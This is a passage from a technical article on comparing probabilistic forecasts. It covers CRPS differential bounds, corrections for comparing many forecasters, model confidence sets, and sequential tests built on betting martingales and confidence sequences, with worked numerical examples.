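Whatever the outcome, the differential, which is the first forecaster's score minus the second's, cannot exceed in absolute value twice the area between the two forecasts' cumulative distribution curves. For two normal forecasts with a mean of 8,000 MW and standard deviations of 500 and 250 MW, this limit is 399 MW, and the differential ranges from −141 to 58 MW. With fixed forecasts, the differential has finite variance even if the outcome follows a Cauchy distribution, which gives each forecaster an infinite expected CRPS.

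The limit is less useful when the forecasts change, because the area between them can itself be heavy-tailed. If two forecasts have the same shape but different centers, the differential is close to the gap between the centers when the outcome is far from both, so a heavy-tailed gap produces heavy-tailed differentials.

The spread can have the same effect. Suppose the outcome is σₜεₜ, where σₜ is the day's volatility and εₜ is an independent shock. If each forecaster scales a fixed distribution by σₜ, the differential is σₜ times a bounded function of εₜ, so it has the same tail index as σₜ. In a GARCH model, that index can be below 2.

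How much this distorts the test depends on how evenly the extreme differentials are split between the two forecasters. Suppose the shocks are normal and σₜ has a tail index of 1.5. If one forecaster uses half the correct spread and the other uses 1.66 times the correct spread, they have the same expected CRPS, and about 56% of the most extreme differentials count against the overconfident forecaster. This is close to the symmetric case, in which the usual test worked well.

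If one forecaster instead tracks volatility correctly and the other always uses the same spread, the second has the worse score in about 95% of the most extreme differentials. The two could still have the same expected CRPS if the first did worse on calm days. The differentials would then resemble those in the skewed simulations, so an evaluator who compares such forecasters on volatile financial data should also run a subsampling test.

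The scaled CRPS removes σₜ from the differential when both forecasters track volatility. But if their spreads differ, the scaled differential grows in proportion to the shock, so it has the tail index of εₜ instead.

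## Comparing many forecasters and checking results as they arrive

At the 5% level, the Diebold-Mariano test has a 5% false alarm rate if an evaluator compares two forecasters once, at a time fixed in advance. Ten forecasters make 45 pairs, so if all ten are equally good and the evaluator tests every pair, about two pairs will look significantly different on average. If their losses are also equally variable and equally correlated, there is a 63% chance that the forecaster in first place will look significantly better than the one in last place.

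The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 45 tests, a p-value has to be below 0.11% to be significant, which raises the critical value from 1.96 to 3.26. The chance of even one false alarm is then at most 5%, however the tests are related. But reaching 80% power for any one pair takes about 2.1 times as many forecasts. Holm's method recovers some of that power. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/45, the next with 5%/44 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

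Evaluators rarely need all 45 answers, and a narrower question needs a smaller correction.

### One benchmark and many rivals

A weather service may only want to know whether any of nine new methods beats its current one. If all ten are equally good, picking the new method with the best results and running a one-sided 5% test on it gives a false alarm about 23% of the time. Keeping the false alarm rate at 5% requires a critical value of 2.42 instead of 1.64, again assuming equally variable and equally correlated losses.

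Halbert White's reality check, published in 2000, finds the critical value from the data:

1. Calculate each rival's average advantage over the benchmark and take the largest.
2. Draw blocks of dates at random, with replacement, keeping all the forecasters' losses from a date together.
3. Recalculate each rival's advantage, subtract its original average, and take the largest again.
4. Repeat many times, and reject if the original maximum is above the 95th percentile of the new ones.

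Step 3 treats every rival as exactly as good as the benchmark, so adding poor rivals raises the critical value. A rival with very noisy losses can also dominate the maximum. Peter Hansen's 2005 test of superior predictive ability divides each rival's advantage by its standard error and reduces the influence of rivals that are clearly worse than the benchmark. As Bauer notes, a rejection by either test shows only that at least one rival is better. Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf (2005) extended White's method to identify which rivals are better.

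### Which forecasters could be the best

Without an obvious benchmark, an evaluator can use the model confidence set, which Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason published in 2011. It contains the forecasters that the evaluator can't rule out as the best. The evaluator tests whether all the forecasters are equally good, removes the worst if the test rejects that hypothesis, and repeats the process with the remaining forecasters until the test no longer rejects it.

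Suppose forecasters A, B, C and D have mean CRPS values of 120, 122, 130 and 136 MW. Apart from the error they all share, each mean has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 MW. When m forecasters remain, the gap between one forecaster's mean CRPS and the group average has a standard error of 3√(1 − 1/m) MW. The test statistic is the largest gap divided by this standard error.

| Forecasters left | Group average | Largest gap | Statistic | Critical value | Result |
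|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 127 MW | D, 9 MW | 3.46 | 2.24 | Remove D |
| A, B, C | 124 MW | C, 6 MW | 2.45 | 2.13 | Remove C |
| A, B | 121 MW | B, 1 MW | 0.47 | 1.96 | Stop |

The 95% confidence set contains A and B. Testing the six pairs with Holm's correction would not have shown a significant difference between C and any other forecaster, but could still have shown that D differs from A and B. With real data, the evaluator estimates the standard errors and critical values by resampling blocks of dates.

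If several forecasters are tied for best, the set contains all of them with a probability of at least 95% in large samples. Bauer explains that if there is a single best forecaster, that probability approaches 100% as the sample grows. A large set may only mean that there is little data, so membership is weak evidence of quality. The method also requires the loss differentials to meet the assumptions of the Diebold-Mariano test.

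### Many series, locations or hours

A forecaster tested on a thousand series has not had a thousand independent trials, because a heat wave or a recession affects many series at once. If the loss differentials of N series have the same variance and a correlation of ρ with one another, their average on a given date is as precise as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent series. For 1,000 series with a correlation of 0.1, this is 9.9, and adding more series can never raise it above 10. An evaluator who treats the series as independent gets a standard error ten times too small.

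The usual solution is to average the differentials over all the series on each date and run the Diebold-Mariano test on the single series of averages. Shared shocks then appear as variation between dates. In 2018 Florian Ziel and Rafał Weron used this approach for electricity prices, combining the errors of a day's 24 hourly forecasts into one daily loss. Researchers also test each hour separately, which shows the hours at which a forecaster has an advantage but requires a correction for running 24 tests.

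Suppose the true advantage at every hour is 1.5 standard errors of that hour's average differential, and the correlation between hours is 0.3. A test of a single hour detects the advantage 32% of the time, even without a correction for multiple testing, and a test of the daily average detects it 74% of the time. But if the forecaster is better at twelve hours and worse by the same amount at the other twelve, the differences cancel in the daily average.

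A panel version of the test covers this case, with the null hypothesis that the expected differential is zero at every hour. The statistic combines the 24 averages using their covariances, and its critical value is 36.4, from a chi-squared distribution with 24 degrees of freedom. The test would almost certainly detect the pattern of opposite differences. When the advantage is the same at every hour, though, its power is only about 24%, because it has to be sensitive to every possible pattern. It also requires estimates of 276 covariances between hours. Estimating the covariances among a thousand series is impractical, so the evaluator has to group the series first, for example by region.

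### Uncertainty in benchmark rankings

An aggregate CRPS, average rank or win rate, such as those used for GIFT-Eval, is a single estimate that doesn't show how uncertain it is. Some benchmarks now report this uncertainty. For example, fev-bench, a set of 100 forecasting tasks that Amazon researchers released in 2025, gives bootstrapped confidence intervals for win rates and skill scores.

The meaning of such an interval depends on what the evaluator resamples. Resampling individual tasks treats them as independent, but GIFT-Eval's tasks are not. If results from the same dataset have a correlation of 0.5 and the 23 datasets contribute equally, the 97 tasks provide about as much information as 37 independent ones. Resampling whole datasets accounts for this correlation. Coelho did the equivalent for stock-index forecasts, whose test windows overlapped in time, by resampling whole calendar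 years and keeping every window from each year drawn. Neither method accounts for benchmark data that a model may have seen in training.

### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

Evaluators want to check results as they arrive, but each check of an ordinary test is another opportunity for the statistic to exceed 1.96 by chance. The table shows the probability of at least one false alarm when the checks are equally spaced and the differentials are independent and normal.

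| Number of checks | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |

With unlimited checks, a false alarm is certain eventually. Ordinary confidence intervals and the model confidence set both fail in this way. In *Sequential model confidence sets*, Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2024) simulated 49 forecasters over 1,000 outcomes and updated a 90% set as the data arrived. The best forecaster stayed in the set throughout in only about 80% of the simulations.

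### Betting against the null hypothesis

Sequential tests avoid this problem by treating the evaluator as a gambler. Let d be forecaster 1's loss minus forecaster 2's. The null hypothesis is that forecaster 1 is at least as good on every occasion, and the gambler starts with $1 and bets against it. If d is always between −100 and 100 MW, one possible bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + 0.005d each day. Their wealth then rises by 20% when d is 40 MW and falls by 10% when d is −20 MW.

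If the null hypothesis is true, the expected value of d is never positive, so the gambler can't expect to gain, whatever happened before. Statisticians call the gambler's wealth a test martingale (strictly, a supermartingale, since it may be expected to fall). Even if the gambler plans to stop on reaching $20, the expected final wealth is at most $1, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The mathematician Jean Ville proved this in 1939. The evaluator can therefore check every day and reject the null hypothesis whenever the wealth reaches $20, with a false alarm rate of at most 5% over the whole test. The gambler may change the size of the bet from day to day, but must choose it before seeing the outcome.

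The same idea gives a confidence sequence, a confidence interval that the evaluator updates after every outcome. For each possible value of the average difference, a gambler bets that the value is wrong. The interval contains every value whose gambler has not yet won enough to rule it out. With 95% probability, every interval in the sequence contains the true value.

### What the sequential methods assume

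Alexander Henzi and Johanna Ziegel (2022) designed their test for probability forecasts of yes-or-no events, so it doesn't apply directly to the CRPS. It assumes nothing about how the events are related over time. Its null hypothesis is that one forecaster is at least as good as the other on every occasion. A rejection doesn't show who is better overall, because the null hypothesis is false even if that forecaster is much better from Monday to Saturday and only slightly worse on Sundays.

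Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, instead tested the average difference so far. They also compared two statistical methods for forecasting rain in Frankfurt one day ahead. On the gambler's scale, the evidence against the claim that the first method was never better exceeded 100, but the evidence against the claim that it was no better on average was only 1.3.

Choe and Ramdas's confidence sequence allows the forecasters' relative accuracy to change in any way over time, but assumes that the loss differentials stay within a fixed range, as they do for the Brier score. For 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019, the 95% confidence sequence put the average Brier score of the website FiveThirtyEight between 0.0006 and 0.0027 above that of betting odds. This is clear evidence that FiveThirtyEight was less accurate, but only very slightly. As Choe and Ramdas stress,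 the result describes the games already played, and applying it to future games requires assuming that they will be similar.

The CRPS meets the fixed-range condition only if the possible outcomes are bounded. For other cases, Choe and Ramdas suggest an approximate confidence sequence that requires slightly more than a finite variance. Coelho found that this sequence can fail badly when the evidence comes from rare misses. In simulations with normally distributed outcomes and two equally good forecasters, a 95% sequence for 99% intervals wrongly excluded zero at some point in about 60% of runs.

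Arnold and colleagues avoid this approximation for the CRPS. The difference between the two forecasts' CRPS values is at most twice the area between their distribution curves. The evaluator knows this limit as soon as both forecasts are issued and can use it to set the day's bet. Squared error and the logarithmic score have no such limit in general.

Their sequential model confidence set runs these bets for many forecasters at once and corrects for the number of comparisons. In the simulation with 49 forecasters, the set never excluded the best one but still contained 8.4 forecasters on average after 1,000 outcomes. The ordinary model confidence set was generally smaller.

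To compare averages over time, the researchers divide each CRPS differential by its limit for that day. This gives every day the same maximum influence, so the ranking can differ from one based on ordinary CRPS. They used this version to compare nine methods of forecasting wind gusts at 166 German weather stations from 2016 to 2023. When they averaged over all stations, two neural networks stayed in the set throughout and the other seven methods dropped out. At 55 individual stations, some methods that had dropped out returned towards the end of the period, after an update to the underlying weather model. A single test at the end might not have shown that these methods had been worse for years.

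Forecasts several steps ahead are harder to test sequentially. With five-day-ahead forecasts, the gambler has to place Tuesday's bet before Monday's is settled. Choe and Ramdas split such forecasts into five sequences, each using every fifth day, but combining the results greatly reduces the test's power. They describe a confidence sequence for this case as an open problem.

### Monitoring coverage

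A gambler can also bet against a forecaster's coverage. If the evaluator suspects that 90% intervals miss 15% of the time, the bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by 0.15/0.10 = 1.5 after a miss and by 0.85/0.90 = 0.944 after a hit. If the probability of a miss is 10% on every date, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.944 = 1, so the expected wealth doesn't grow. If the true miss rate is 15%, the wealth typically reaches $20 after about 245 days. For a 1% VaR with a true miss rate of 2%, the corresponding bet takes about 765 trading days, or three years.

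This test remains valid when checked daily, unlike Kupiec's. Its null hypothesis is conditional coverage, so a gambler who suspects that misses cluster can bet more on a miss after a miss. Each outcome is either a hit or a miss, so unbounded scores are not a problem. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel developed sequential tests of calibration in 2021. For a whole distribution, the gambler can bet on where the next PIT value will fall.

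*Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection* (2026) presents a method for choosing between conformal models subject to a coverage requirement. The method uses confidence sequences to find which models certainly meet the requirement and which still might. It keeps a model that might meet the requirement only if that model's loss is no higher than the lowest loss among those that certainly do. With a chosen probability, the resulting set contains the best eligible models at every date.

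### The price of checking at any time

Coelho estimates that a confidence sequence needs two to three times as many forecasts as the Diebold-Mariano test for the same power. In simulations of interval forecasts, it needed 1.9 to 3.3 times as many. At sample sizes where the Diebold-Mariano test detected the worse forecaster about 80% of the time, the confidence sequence did so 12% to 38% of the time. Replacing the normal approximation with a guarantee that holds in samples of any size accounts for a factor of about 1.9 in the number of forecasts needed.

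The method of constructing the sequence matters even more. Coelho's method estimates the variance of the differentials from the data. A simpler version that uses only the differentials' possible range needed 50 to 73 times as many forecasts for 99.5% intervals.

Coelho compared the two halves of each real record. For 99% intervals, the Diebold-Mariano test gave 49 significant results in the first half, and about 44 of them held up in the second. The confidence sequence gave only 15, all of which held up. An evaluator using the confidence sequence instead of the Diebold-Mariano test would have avoided about five wrong conclusions but missed 29 correct ones.

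An evaluator who needs only a few checks can manage with fewer forecasts by planning the checks in advance. For four equally spaced checks, raising the critical value from 1.96 to 2.36 brings the overall false alarm rate back to 5%, and reaching 80% power takes about 20% more forecasts than with a single check. This method relies on the normal approximation and doesn't allow for unplanned checks.
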